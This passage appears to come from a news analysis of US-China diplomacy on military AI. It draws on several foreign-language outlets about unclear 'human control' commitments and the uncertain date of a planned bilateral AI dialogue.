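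Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no specific limits on military systems. The Americans haven't explained what counts as human involvement either. It could mean a commander confirming every strike, or only approving the whole operation and leaving the rest to machines.

The September announcement had promised another exchange on AI by November. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson wouldn't give a date and referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments later settled on 27 November, but it is not publicly clear whether the meeting took place. Washington could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, though neither side's account of it mentions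 sharing testing methods.
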